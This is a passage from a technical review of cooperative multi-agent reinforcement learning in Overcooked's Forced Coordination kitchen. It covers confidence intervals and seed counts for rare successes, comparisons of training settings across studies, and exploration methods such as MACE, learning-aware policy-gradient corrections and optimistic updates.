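Even taking the four IPPO successes at face value, 4 out of 25 is a rough estimate of the true success rate. The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for counts this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several intervals on simulated data and found that the textbook one and the bootstrap both contained the true rate less often than they should. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For an observed rate $\hat p$ from $n$ runs, the Wilson interval is

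$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. SciPy, a standard Python library, has a function for it.

| Successes in 25 seeds | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 13% |
| 1 | −4% to 12% | 1% to 20% |
| 2 | −3% to 19% | 2% to 25% |
| 4 | 2% to 30% | 6% to 35% |

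The top row matters most in this kitchen. A learner that fails on all 25 seeds could still have a true success rate of 10%, but the textbook formula gives a confidence interval of zero width.

The Wilson intervals for IPPO (6% to 35%) and peer-only (1% to 20%) overlap a lot, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether two rates differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. Given five successes in 50 runs, chance alone would split them between the two learners at least as unevenly as four to one about 35% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. If only seeds that delivered soup count as successes, the split is two to one, which is no evidence of a difference. If one learner succeeds on none of 25 seeds, the other has to succeed on at least six before the test gives a p-value below the conventional 5%.

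The shared starting weights would allow a more sensitive test that uses only the seeds where one learner succeeded and the other failed. The paper doesn't list the per-seed results needed for this test, but with so few successes it wouldn't have helped anyway. The p-value would be 0.38 if peer-only's success was on a seed where IPPO failed, and 0.25 otherwise.

A difference between two learners on one seed could easily be luck, though the paper attributes such differences to the corrections. Both learners start with the same weights, but their cooks still sample their actions. Once the learners' policies differ, their cooks have different experiences, and one pair may make a soup by chance when the other doesn't.

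*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) showed how much the random seed alone can change results. It reports ten training runs of the same algorithm on a simulated running task, with identical settings except for the seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves were significantly different (p = 0.0016).

Small studies are especially risky when success is rare. Carroll and colleagues used five seeds, which is common in this field. If a learner succeeds 16% of the time, then the chance that five seeds all fail is

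$$0.84^5 \approx 42\%.$$

Another 18% of five-seed studies would see two or more successes and report a success rate of at least 40%. So two careful teams could run the same learner in the same kitchen and disagree about whether it works. A study needs 18 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Comparing two learners takes many more. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of seeds when comparing average returns, and warn that the error estimates can be wrong when the data break the test's assumptions. Returns that are mostly zero break them badly, so it makes more sense to plan around success rates. These are approximate numbers of seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level:

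| True success rates | Seeds per learner |
|---|---|
| 4% and 16% | 97 |
| 16% and 32% | 110 |
| 16% and 50% | 29 |

With 25 seeds per learner, the experiment had at most about a one-in-four chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 16% to 32%, so it was too small to rank the five learners. It was large enough to detect a correction that made most runs succeed, and it is fairly good evidence that none of the four corrections did so within 1 million steps.

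Running 110 seeds takes a manageable amount of compute. Shcherbinin and colleagues used about 350 GPU-hours for about 600 runs across five environments, an average of roughly 35 minutes per run. At that rate, two sets of 110 runs would take about 130 GPU-hours. In Rutherford and colleagues' fast version of the game, where a PPO run takes about a minute, the same 220 runs would take under four hours.

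### The test and the training budget

Greedy evaluation probably understates how well the learners performed. Shcherbinin and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it affects all five learners equally and so is unlikely to change their order. That would be true if all the policies were equally random at the end of training. But the corrections may well change how quickly a policy becomes less random, and greedy selection lowers scores most for pairs whose policies are still fairly random. Testing each pair with both greedy and sampled actions would show whether the order changes, and would take little extra work.

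They also counted successes only at the final checkpoint. A pair that learned to make soup by 600,000 steps but lost the skill by 900,000 counts as a failure, the same as a pair that never made any. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) recommend scoring the best policy found during training, using ten times as many test episodes as usual. The pair that lost the skill would then count as a success. However, Agarwal and colleagues warn that scores based on a maximum aren't comparable with final scores, and found that switching between the two could change which algorithm looked better. For this kitchen it would be sensible to report both scores, since finding the sequence and keeping it are separate problems.

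The cooks trained for only 1 million steps, while Gorsane and colleagues suggest a default of 20 million for on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn only from fresh experience. They also suggest ten training runs by default, but that is too few here. At a 16% success rate, there is a 17% chance that all ten runs fail.

### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the final return of every seed. For 25 seeds and five learners, that is only 125 numbers, and having them would have made the inferences above unnecessary. Listing the number of soups separately from the shaped points would be even better. Papers in this field often report much less. Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found that a third had no proper measure of uncertainty.

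The next number to report is the share of successful seeds, with a Wilson interval. The threshold for success should be fixed before the main runs, and in Forced Coordination it should be a number of deliveries. One soup per episode is a reasonable minimum for counting a pair as having found the sequence, and a second, higher threshold can show how many pairs play well.

The experimenter should also decide beforehand how to treat runs that crash. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) handles this well. Six of its eight runs escaped a long plateau, and the other two stalled and then crashed. The paper counts the crashed runs as failures, giving 6 out of 8, and notes that leaving them out would give 6 out of 6.

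The average time to the first soup can be misleading, because most seeds may never deliver one. Suppose that four of 25 seeds deliver their first soup at 300,000, 500,000, 700,000 and 900,000 steps, and the other 21 deliver none in the first 1 million. The average for the four is 600,000 steps, but most seeds took longer than that or never learned. Plotting the share of seeds that have delivered a soup by each point in training avoids this problem. The curve should use the training episodes, because tests with greedy cooks every 25,000 steps can detect the first soup long after it was delivered in training.

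The last figure is the average return among successful seeds, which should be reported alongside the success rate because the two can move in opposite directions. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on arithmetic-like tasks with hundreds of seeds per model size, and the results split into successes and failures. On one task, the average among successful runs kept rising as the models grew, but the overall average fell over some ranges because fewer runs succeeded.

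The average among successful seeds can also mislead when used to compare learners. If a new method rescues pairs that would otherwise have failed, but those pairs make only one or two soups each, the average falls even though the method has made no pair worse.

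## Which learners and training budgets have succeeded

Most runs in the 25-seed experiment failed, but other researchers have trained pairs that learned to deliver soup in Forced Coordination in every run. *OvercookedV2* reports the best-documented case, in which ten pairs trained with IPPO averaged 199 points in the original kitchen, with a standard deviation of 1. If one pair had scored zero, the standard deviation would have been at least 66, so all ten pairs learned the sequence.

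The difference in success rates is too large to be luck. If success means delivering soup, ten successful pairs out of ten give a Wilson interval of 72% to 100% for the true success rate, while two apparent successes in 25 for Shcherbinin and colleagues' IPPO give 2% to 25%. But the two cooks in each of the ten successful pairs shared one network and trained for ten times as long, and several other settings also differed.

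### The settings side by side

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained pairs without shared weights. They wanted to know whether popular cooperative benchmarks require memory and coordination. Their 37 test scenarios include two versions of Forced Coordination: the original kitchen and one from the *OvercookedV2* software, which can limit how far each cook sees.

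| | Carroll and colleagues, self-play | Rutherford and colleagues, IPPO | *OvercookedV2*, IPPO | Tessera and colleagues, original kitchen | Tessera and colleagues, V2 kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | shared | shared | shared | separate | separate |
| Critic's input | own view | own view | own view | own view | own view, or centralised |
| Total steps | not listed | 5 million | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
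| Steps per update | 12,000 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| Entropy weight | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Shaping ends at | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Seeds | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Episode length | 400 | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Score | chart only | chart only | 199 ± 1 | chart only | MAPPO 35 above IPPO |

In the first four columns, each cook's own view covers the whole kitchen. The 12,000 steps in each of Carroll and colleagues' updates come from 30 kitchens running in parallel, with one full game from each. The 16,384 steps come from 64 kitchens, with 256 steps from each.

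A score of 199 is about ten soups per game. The researchers matched the original game's dynamics, so their games probably last 400 steps too. If so, these pairs came close to the limit of 11 soups for one pot but stayed far below the limit of 20 for two. According to the same paper, earlier policies struggled to use both pots.

Carroll and colleagues describe their agents' self-play performance as excellent but report results for this kitchen only in charts, so *OvercookedV2* is the only one of these studies with a usable score and a measure of spread. Urgun's ten MAPPO seeds, which also shared actor weights, are a second case in which every seed apparently succeeded.

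Published settings are also the ones that did well in tuning. Rutherford and colleagues tuned their own settings and got better scores than with the original ones, and Tessera and colleagues tuned theirs for each kitchen. Papers rarely report the settings that failed during tuning, so these results show that IPPO can be made to work, but not that it usually works on the first attempt.

### Pairs with separate networks

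Tessera and colleagues' runs in the original kitchen come close to the experiment needed to answer this question. The team used nearly the same settings as *OvercookedV2*, including the number of parallel kitchens and the shaping schedule, but gave each cook its own network because sharing weights can confuse comparisons when agents have different jobs.

Their tables list the differences between learners' scores, not the scores themselves. In this kitchen, the median difference between pairs with memory and pairs without it is zero, which would be the result whether both groups made ten soups or none.

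Their code is public, so rerunning it and recording every seed's deliveries would be an easy way to learn more about strictly independent PPO. The configuration files are worth checking first, because the paper lists a sweep over shaping schedules of 2.5 million and 15 million steps but reports selecting one of 5 million.

Results from the V2 kitchen are more informative. Tessera and colleagues compared IPPO with MAPPO there by pairing runs that used the same seed, and MAPPO's median advantage was 34.7 points. MAPPO therefore beat IPPO by at least 34.7 points in at least half of the pairs. Because the kitchen has no penalties, IPPO can't score below zero, so MAPPO must have scored at least 34.7 in those pairs.

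Those points almost certainly came from delivered soups. Every difference in their Overcooked tables is a multiple of 0.3125, allowing for rounding. Medians of 32-game averages produce this pattern when each soup is worth 20 points, and points from shaped rewards would have broken it. These MAPPO pairs therefore averaged at least 1.7 soups per game, even though each cook had its own actor.

This doesn't show the same for IPPO, whose pairs could have scored anything from zero upwards. For IPPO with separate networks, the best evidence of success is still the 25-seed experiment. Four of its IPPO pairs passed the paper's threshold, and two of them apparently delivered soup in the final test. Few pairs succeeded, but they are enough to show that separate updates don't make the sequence impossible to learn.

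Carroll and colleagues' population training was only partly independent. Each population had three agents with separate networks. The researchers trained every pairing, holding one agent fixed while the other learned, so the learner did not have to adapt to a changing partner. They also replaced the worst agent with a modified copy of the best one. After a few replacements, all three agents could descend from the same network, and a discovery by one agent could spread by copying. The method is therefore a poor test of whether two cooks can learn without sharing anything.

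### Does a centralised critic help?

In the V2 kitchen, a centralised critic has an obvious advantage because it receives information that a single cook can't see. MAPPO outperformed IPPO in ten of the eleven V2 kitchens that Tessera and colleagues tried. If the critic made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time, so the critic probably helps when each cook's view is limited.

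The case for a centralized critic is weaker in the original kitchen. Rutherford and colleagues didn't train MAPPO in Overcooked, reasoning that each agent already sees everything, and Tessera and colleagues left it out of the original kitchens for the same reason. A centralized critic could still gain one piece of information, the partner's current action. Suppose the pot cook happens to load an onion just as the supply cook turns left. A critic that receives the pot cook's action as input can account for the loading, so the turn gets less undeserved credit.

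In *Getting AI to Cooperate*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Groenendijk (2023) added a centralised critic to the PPO code in the Overcooked-AI package and gave it the partner's action. He trained agents in self-play in four kitchens, including Forced Coordination, where results were similar with and without the centralised critic. The only clear difference was in Coordination Ring, where agents trained with the centralised critic scored about 35 points more in self-play.

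Groenendijk's test was small, and he used the existing settings for both versions and had no time to tune either. Each score is an average over three games, and his summary chart shows each learner's highest average from all of training, which favours the learner whose scores vary more. He doesn't say how many seeds he trained, so we can't tell from the result whether either critic makes runs fail less often.

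The method may also have a flaw. He describes the critic as receiving the cook's own action as well as its partner's. Once accurate, such a critic would already account for the effect of the cook's action, so the advantage would average zero for every action and the actor would have nothing to learn from. Elsewhere he describes the partner's action as the only extra input, so the code may not have this problem.

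A centralised critic probably does not explain the high scores in the original kitchen, since the ten pairs in *OvercookedV2* succeeded without one.

### How a shared network could help

The clearest benefit of sharing parameters is that skills transfer between the two roles. Suppose the pot cook earns points for loading onions. Its updates make "interact" more likely when a cook is holding an onion and facing something useful. The same updates would make the supply cook more likely to pass an onion by putting it on the counter, even though it earns nothing directly for this under the usual shaping.

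Sharing a network could also cause problems. The pot cook has to learn to pick up onions from the counter, but a supply cook that did the same would take back the onion it had just put down. The network therefore has to learn to act differently on each side of the counter.

A smaller benefit shows up in the delay model from the earlier section, in which a pair earns $20pq$. If the cooks share a single logit, then $p = q$, the return is $20p^2$, and gradient ascent gives

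$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 40p^3(1-p)^2.$$

This is twice as fast as two separate learners that start from the same point, so the escape time falls from $1/(40p_0^2)$ to $1/(80p_0^2)$. Halving the escape time helps, but a pair that needed 100 times its training budget would still fail. Sharing would probably have to transfer skills to raise a success rate from 8% to nearly 100%.

Sharing a network also gives it more data if the code trains on both cooks' experience, because each step of the game then provides two examples for one network instead of one example for each of two. An experiment that compares shared with separate networks should account for this, for instance by including separate learners trained for twice as many steps.

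### Steps per update

An update based on more games is more likely to include a soup. If a pair makes a soup by chance in one game out of 500, an update based on one 400-step game has a 0.2% chance of including a soup, while an update based on 12,000 steps, or 30 games, has a 5.8% chance.

This doesn't produce any more soups. Over 1 million steps, the pair plays 2,500 games and makes about five soups either way, as long as its policy stays the same. What changes is the number of updates that contain no soup:

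| | 400 steps per update | 12,000 steps per update |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in 1 million steps | 2,500 | 83 |
| Updates with a soup | 5 | 5 |
| Updates without a soup for each one with | 499 | 16 |

With a sparse reward, a batch in which no soup is delivered gives no useful learning signal, but updating on it can still make the policy drift, especially if the code rescales advantages. The learner with smaller batches makes about 30 times as many of these updates between soups, so it has more chances to drift away from what it learned from the last soup.

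Shaped reward weakens this argument, since most updates then contain some useful signal. Small batches also have an advantage, because once soups become common, a learner that updates 2,500 times can build on them faster than one that updates 83 times. Groenendijk reports that Yu and colleagues recommend larger batches and fewer passes over each one for MAPPO, but none of the studies in the table varied the batch size in Forced Coordination.

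Another way to learn more from a rare soup is to use a replay buffer, which stores past experience so that the learner can train on it repeatedly. PPO doesn't use one. Rutherford and colleagues compared IPPO with two Q-learning methods that do, independent Q-learning and value decomposition networks (VDN). VDN trains the sum of the two cooks' value estimates to predict their joint return. All three methods shared parameters between the cooks.

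IPPO did better than both across the five kitchens combined. That is some evidence against the buffer, but the training budgets may have been very unequal. The settings table lists 5 million training steps for IPPO and 100,000 for Q-learning, which would be 250 games. The 100,000 could be a misprint, since the Q-learning runs took about ten times as long.

### The entropy bonus

To see how much the entropy weight matters, consider a single state where each action $a$ has a fixed advantage $A(a)$. The policy that maximises the average advantage plus $c$ times the entropy is

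$$\pi(a) \propto e^{A(a)/c}.$$

Suppose advantages are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and putting an onion on the counter looks 0.1 worse than the best alternative.

| Entropy weight | Probability of passing, relative to the best action |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.04 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% |

With a weight of 0.1, the supply cook keeps passing onions often enough for its partner to learn to use them, but with 0.01 it eventually almost stops passing them. Real runs end long before they reach this limit, so the actual difference is smaller, but it should be in the same direction.

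The random actions that come with a high weight also interrupt a sequence of 17 interactions. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless trained capable pairs with a weight of 0.1.

A low entropy weight may slow discovery, but it doesn't rule it out. Shcherbinin and colleagues used a weight of 0.01, which may help explain their result. *OvercookedV2* also includes a set of runs with a weight of 0.01, in versions of all five original kitchens where the cooks could see only two cells in each direction and started in random places. It reports high scores in all five. These pairs had a shared network with memory, and each update used 65,536 steps, so other settings may have made up for the low entropy weight. The MAPPO pairs in Tessera and colleagues' V2 kitchen also used 0.01.

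### Training length and shaping

The 25-seed runs ended after 1 million steps, while the successful runs in the table had 5 or 10 million. In the rare-discovery model, the difference in training length alone could account for most of the gap in success, since the share of successful runs rises from 7% at 1 million steps to 89% at 10 million.

Comparing the successful pairs after 1 million steps with the 25-seed results would be unfair, because the successful pairs' training schedules assume a long run. In *OvercookedV2*, the learning rate rises gradually over the first 5% of training, which is 500,000 steps, and then falls for the rest. At 1 million steps, those pairs had made only 61 of their 610 updates and had spent half of that time in the warm-up.

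The shaping schedules differ less than they appear to. One way to compare them is to add up the weight of the shaped reward over the whole run. A linear schedule that ends at 2.5 million steps is equivalent to 1.25 million steps at full weight, and one that ends at 5 million is equivalent to 2.5 million. Shcherbinin and colleagues kept the shaped reward at half weight for 1 million steps, but they also halved each cook's share of the delivery reward. Relative to the delivery reward, that is equivalent to 1 million steps at full weight, not much less than Carroll and colleagues' pairs received.

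The longer runs also included training without shaping. Carroll and colleagues' shaping schedule ended at 2.5 million steps. Rutherford and colleagues' pairs trained for another 2.5 million steps after their shaping ended, and the *OvercookedV2* pairs for another 5 million. This extra training helps a pair refine a sequence it has already found, but it probably does little for a pair that has yet to deliver anything.

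Training length and shared weights seem the most likely explanations. Entropy seems less likely, because pairs have succeeded with the same low entropy weight. The effect of update size is hard to judge, because every successful run used at least 12,000 steps per update. This ranking is a guess, since the studies changed several things at once, including the network design. *OvercookedV2* reports that a design like Carroll and colleagues' no longer learned well in harder kitchens, and that adding three small convolutional layers at the start improved performance significantly.

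### An experiment that would separate the causes

The simplest useful test would keep the *OvercookedV2* settings but give each cook its own network. Researchers could first confirm that shared networks succeed on nearly every seed, then run 25 seeds with separate networks. If nearly all of those succeed too, shared weights can't be the main cause of the success. If most fail, sharing matters a great deal, at least with those settings.

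To compare several causes, an experimenter can vary them together in a factorial experiment, which trains pairs on every combination of settings:

| Factor | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | separate | shared |
| Steps per update | 1,600 (4 games) | 16,000 (40 games) |
| Entropy weight | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The three factors give eight combinations. With 28 seeds for each, there are 224 runs, and each run counts towards all three comparisons. For example, 112 runs have shared networks and 112 have separate ones, with the same mix of batch sizes and entropy weights in each half. That is about enough to detect a rise in the average success rate from 16% to 32%. Testing the factors separately would take 110 seeds per group for each factor.

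The experimenter can test the effect of training length without separate runs by training every pair for 10 million steps and recording the share of successful seeds at 1, 2, 5 and 10 million. The learning rate and the shaped reward must stay constant throughout so that these checkpoints are comparable with shorter runs. The critic can stay the same in all runs, because the case for a centralised critic is weak in a fully observable kitchen.

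The best learning rate probably depends on the batch size, so using a single value for all eight combinations could make one batch size look worse than it is. It would be fairer to try the same few learning rates for each combination on a handful of pilot seeds, pick the best for each, and leave those seeds out of the final count.

Final success rates also can't show whether entropy or batch size helps pairs with a shared network if every such pair delivers soup by 10 million steps. Recording when each seed first delivers soup would still show it.

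The factors may also interact. For instance, large updates might help separate learners a lot but shared learners hardly at all. Detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size, so 224 runs would reveal only large interactions. At Rutherford and colleagues' speed of about one minute for 5 million steps, the basic experiment would take around seven and a half hours on one graphics processor, and four times as many runs would take a little over a day. Runs with small updates would be slower because they use fewer kitchens in parallel.

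## Helping independent learners find the sequence

Giving both cooks the same network is probably the easiest fix, but it isn't an option when each cook has to learn separately. Training for longer is the next easiest, though it may not be enough when the reward is sparse. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn Overcooked kitchens one after another, reports that agents rewarded only for deliveries are unlikely to complete a full delivery, even in its easiest kitchens, unless something directs their exploration.

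Several methods give the cooks more help while keeping their networks separate. Most of the evidence comes from other games or easier kitchens, and some methods need the cooks to share information during training.

### Rewarding a cook for its partner's discoveries

A common way to make agents explore is to reward novelty, meaning situations they have rarely seen. If each cook sees only its own side of the counter, its novelty reward ignores what happens on the other side. Suppose the left cook has put a tomato on the counter a hundred times, and the right cook now drops one into the pot for the first time. This is new for the pair, but the left cook can't see the pot. It sees only what it has seen many times before, so it gets almost no reward for the pass that made this possible.

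Jiang and colleagues designed MACE (multi-agent coordinated exploration) to deal with this. Their cooks train with IPPO and share no weights. At every training step, each cook sends the other a single number, the novelty of what it has just seen, but the cooks send nothing after training.

In the kitchens, cook $i$ measures novelty by the error

$$u_t^i = \lVert f(o_{t+1}^i;\theta) - \bar f(o_{t+1}^i)\rVert,$$

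where $o_{t+1}^i$ is what the cook sees after acting, $\bar f$ is a network with fixed random weights, and $f$ is a second network that learns to copy the first one's output. The copy is accurate for familiar observations and poor for new ones. The error shrinks as the cook sees the same thing again, so this bonus fades without an annealing schedule.

Each cook then earns the sum of both novelties:

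$$r_{\text{nov}} = u_t^1 + u_t^2.$$

Now the left cook benefits when the right cook discovers the pot. But, as with a shared shaped reward, it also gets credit for whatever else it was doing at the time. MACE therefore adds a reward for actions that seem to have helped. Let $z_t^j$ be the discounted total of the novelty that partner $j$ finds from step $t$ onwards. Cook $i$ receives

$$r_{\text{hin}}^i = z_t^j \,\log\frac{p(a_t^i \mid o_t^i, z_t^j)}{\pi^i(a_t^i \mid o_t^i)}.$$

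The denominator is the probability the cook's policy gave to its action. The numerator is the probability of that action in hindsight, given how much novelty the partner went on to find. Another small network estimates the numerator from past episodes.

Suppose a cook passes a tomato 10% of the time in some situation, but 40% of the time in the cases where the partner's later novelty came to 5. The hindsight reward for passing is then $5 \log 4 \approx 6.9$. If the cook had passed 10% of the time in those cases too, passing would have made no difference and the reward would be zero.

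The full training reward is the task reward plus $r_{\text{nov}} + \lambda r_{\text{hin}}$, with $\lambda = 0.1$ in the kitchens. On average, the hindsight reward equals a weighted form of mutual information, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. The weighting matters because ordinary mutual information can be just as high when an action steers the partner between two familiar outcomes as when it leads the partner to a new one.

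Jiang and colleagues compared MACE with three partial versions of itself:

| IPPO plus | Grid puzzles with doors and switches | Divided kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Own novelty | solved none of the three | behind MACE in all three |
| Summed novelty | better than own novelty | behind MACE in all three |
| Own novelty and hindsight reward | better than own novelty | behind summed novelty in all three, especially Narrow |
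| Summed novelty and hindsight reward (MACE) | best in all three | best in Base, Narrow and Large |

Each kitchen result is a learning curve averaged over eight seeds, with a band showing the standard error. The paper gives no final scores or success counts, so the averages don't show how many seeds succeeded. In at least one of the paper's StarCraft results, an average win rate of about 37.5% came from three of eight seeds winning every game. The kitchen comparison leaves out IPPO with no novelty reward, so it doesn't show how much rewarding a cook for its own novelty helps.

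It's hard to say how much of this would carry over to Forced Coordination. Jiang and colleagues' task is much easier, with one tomato and no cooking time. In the standard game, each cook also sees the whole kitchen, so its own novelty score already covers its partner's side, which removes the main reason for sharing scores. Large is the closest match because its cooks also had unrestricted views, and MACE still did better there. The hindsight reward may have been enough to help, or adding two similar novelty scores may simply have doubled the bonus. Training some cooks with twice their own novelty score would help distinguish between these explanations.

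Novelty rewards also encourage useless discoveries. For example, a learner is rewarded for covering the counter with dishes while that state is still new, but in Forced Coordination this leaves no room to pass onions.

*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) tries to direct exploration more narrowly by rewarding an agent for observations that meaningfully change how likely the agents' combined observations are. This favours situations where the agents' observations are strongly correlated, and gives less reward for exploring what a partner has already covered. Adding a bonus for each agent's own exploration worked even better. The reward suits a handoff because an onion on the counter matters to both cooks, but a kitchen full of dishes might earn it too.

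### Anticipating what the partner will learn

Ordinary policy gradient treats the partner as fixed during each update, even though the partner is about to update too. A learner could instead account for how its current behaviour will change what its partner learns next. If passing more onions teaches the pot cook to use them, passing is worth more than its immediate return.

Shcherbinin and colleagues studied this with Meta-MAPG, a method that other researchers had developed for rapid adaptation. It simulates several future updates by both agents and differentiates the final return through all of them. The resulting update is

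$$F(\phi) = v(\phi) + \lambda\big[M^{\text{own}}(\phi) + M^{\text{peer}}(\phi)\big],$$

where $\phi$ contains both agents' policy weights, $v$ is the ordinary gradient, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the corrections. The terms $M^{\text{own}}$ and $M^{\text{peer}}$ are the own-learning and peer-learning corrections from the 25-seed test, which account for an agent's effect on its own later updates and on its partner's. At a Nash equilibrium the own-learning term is zero, but the peer-learning term usually isn't, so it can change which equilibrium nearby runs reach.

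Whether that change helps depends on a local alignment condition. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the correction at the equilibrium the experimenter wants. The condition is

$$\mu_M = -\,\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\frac{J+J^\top}{2}\right) > 0,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ means the largest eigenvalue. In words, a small step away from the equilibrium in any direction must change the correction in a way that pushes back. If the ordinary gradient pulls nearby runs in at rate $\mu$, the corrected one has a rate based on $\mu + \lambda\mu_M$. For small $\lambda$, the region from which the theory guarantees convergence grows as well.

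The correction doesn't vanish at the equilibrium, so it also slightly shifts the point where learning settles, by an amount roughly proportional to $\lambda$. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore remove the correction after a warm-up period. If the run is inside the guaranteed region by then and stays there, ordinary policy gradient takes it to an equilibrium of the original game.

They tested this on Stag Hunt and on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. These are the shares of 100 seeds that ended in cooperation:

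| Learner | Stag Hunt | Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term | 42% | 32% |
| With both terms | 42% | 37% |

On a 441-point map of Stag Hunt, the correction enlarged the cooperative basin from 27.0% to 42.6%. If a point counts as a success when at least half its seeds cooperated, the correction turned 72 failures into successes and made no successful point fail.

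These results look solid for such small games. Scaling up the ordinary gradient to match the size of the corrected updates left cooperation at 27.2%, so larger steps don't explain the gain. Stronger corrections helped more, with cooperation reaching 62.8% of the grid at $\lambda = 5$. Removing the correction partway through made no visible difference; the success rate over 80 seeds was 42.5%, compared with 41.25% when it stayed on. The researchers didn't calculate $\mu_M$, but found that the correction mostly pointed towards cooperation.

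#### Why the gain may not carry over to the kitchen

The same corrections gave no established gain in the 25-seed kitchen test. The simple models of the kitchen suggest a reason. With $p$ as the supply cook's probability of passing and $q$ as the pot cook's probability of using what it receives, the peer-learning term for the supply cook is roughly

$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{supply}}}{\partial q} \times \frac{\partial(\Delta q)}{\partial p}.$$

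The first factor is how much the supply cook gains if its partner tries more often. The second is how much the partner's next update, $\Delta q$, increases when the supply cook passes more often. In Stag Hunt both factors are positive, because a hunter always benefits when the other goes for the stag.

In the delay model, where $J = 20pq$ and the policies use logits, both factors are positive but tiny at the start. Suppose both probabilities are 0.01 and the partner's simulated update has a step size of 1. The peer-learning term is then

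$$20pq(1-q)^2 \approx 0.002$$

times the ordinary gradient. A pot cook that almost never uses an onion learns almost nothing from receiving one, so the supply cook has hardly any influence on its learning.

The trap model is worse. Both cooks share the cost of a failed attempt there, so $J = 20pq - 2p - 2q$ and the first factor is $20p - 2$. This is negative when $p$ is below 0.1, and the correction then pushes the supply cook towards passing less. When the cooks adjust their probabilities directly with a simulated step size $\alpha$, their two corrected slopes add up to

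$$(20(p+q)-4)(1+20\alpha).$$

The sum still changes sign at $p + q = 0.2$, so the correction speeds up learning in both directions without enlarging the good basin.

The best case for the correction is a supply cook that has learned to take a dish for 3 points and keep it. Those points go to the supply cook alone, so it always gains if its partner gets better at using what it passes. With both probabilities at 0.05, its slope changes from $-2$ to $-2 + 20\alpha$, which is positive for any $\alpha$ above 0.1. But it would be simpler to remove the reward for taking a dish.

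The neural version also differs from the theory. Shcherbinin and colleagues call it a "practical proxy" and "not a theorem-level object". It estimates the effect of a single simulated learning step with a step size of 0.1, and limits each correction to the size of the ordinary gradient. When a pair gets no reward and the ordinary gradient is close to zero, the correction must be too. The alignment condition is also hard to check for two large networks.

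The timed learner dropped the corrections halfway through and failed, but the theory guarantees convergence only for runs that have already entered the right region. Anyone retrying the method should remove the corrections after a set number of soups, not at a fixed time. The cooks would also need access to each other's policies during training, which is much more than the single number MACE requires.

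### Optimistic updates

A cook's early attempts at a handoff usually fail because its partner doesn't know what to do. Optimistic learners give less weight to these failures. Matignon and colleagues' hysteretic Q-learning, from 2007, does this with two learning rates. If $\delta$ is the difference between what an action turned out to be worth and its current estimate $Q$, the update is

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \begin{cases}\alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0\\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0\end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \alpha > \beta.$$

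Suppose passing an onion earns 3 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. An ordinary learner's estimate settles around 0.3. If $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$, the hysteretic estimate settles around

$$\frac{0.1 \times 3}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 1.6.$$

If the cook could earn a safe 1 point some other way, the ordinary learner would take it and the hysteretic learner would keep passing. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains, setting $\beta$ equal to $\alpha$ gives ordinary Q-learning, while moving $\beta$ towards 0 and $\alpha$ towards 1 gives a fully optimistic method that ignores bad outcomes.

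Lenient learners ignore low rewards early in training, when the partner probably caused them, and gradually become ordinary learners that estimate average rewards. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied this method to neural networks. According to *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), lenient learning did better than hysteretic and ordinary independent learning in grid worlds with two agents. The same paper notes that neither hysteretic nor lenient learners can distinguish a partner's mistake from randomness in the environment. This matters less in Overcooked, where the kitchen itself has no randomness.

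PPO learns from advantages, so it needs a different version. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces every negative advantage with zero. A milder version multiplies negative advantages by a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1. In the onion example, if the critic predicts 0.3 points, ten passes produce one advantage of $+2.7$ and nine of $-0.3$. These add up to zero, so ordinary PPO gets no net push towards passing. Replacing the negative advantages with zero leaves only the $+2.7$, which pushes the policy towards passing more often.

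They tested this on MAPPO in the climbing and penalty games. Dividing their scores by the 25 rounds in each episode gives:

| Game | MAPPO | Optimistic MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 7 | 11 |
| Penalty of 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Penalty of 25 | 2 | 10 |
| No penalty | 10 | 10 |

The last row is the most relevant to Forced Coordination with a sparse reward, because neither involves penalties. Ordinary MAPPO already finds the best outcome in that row, so optimism cannot improve on it.

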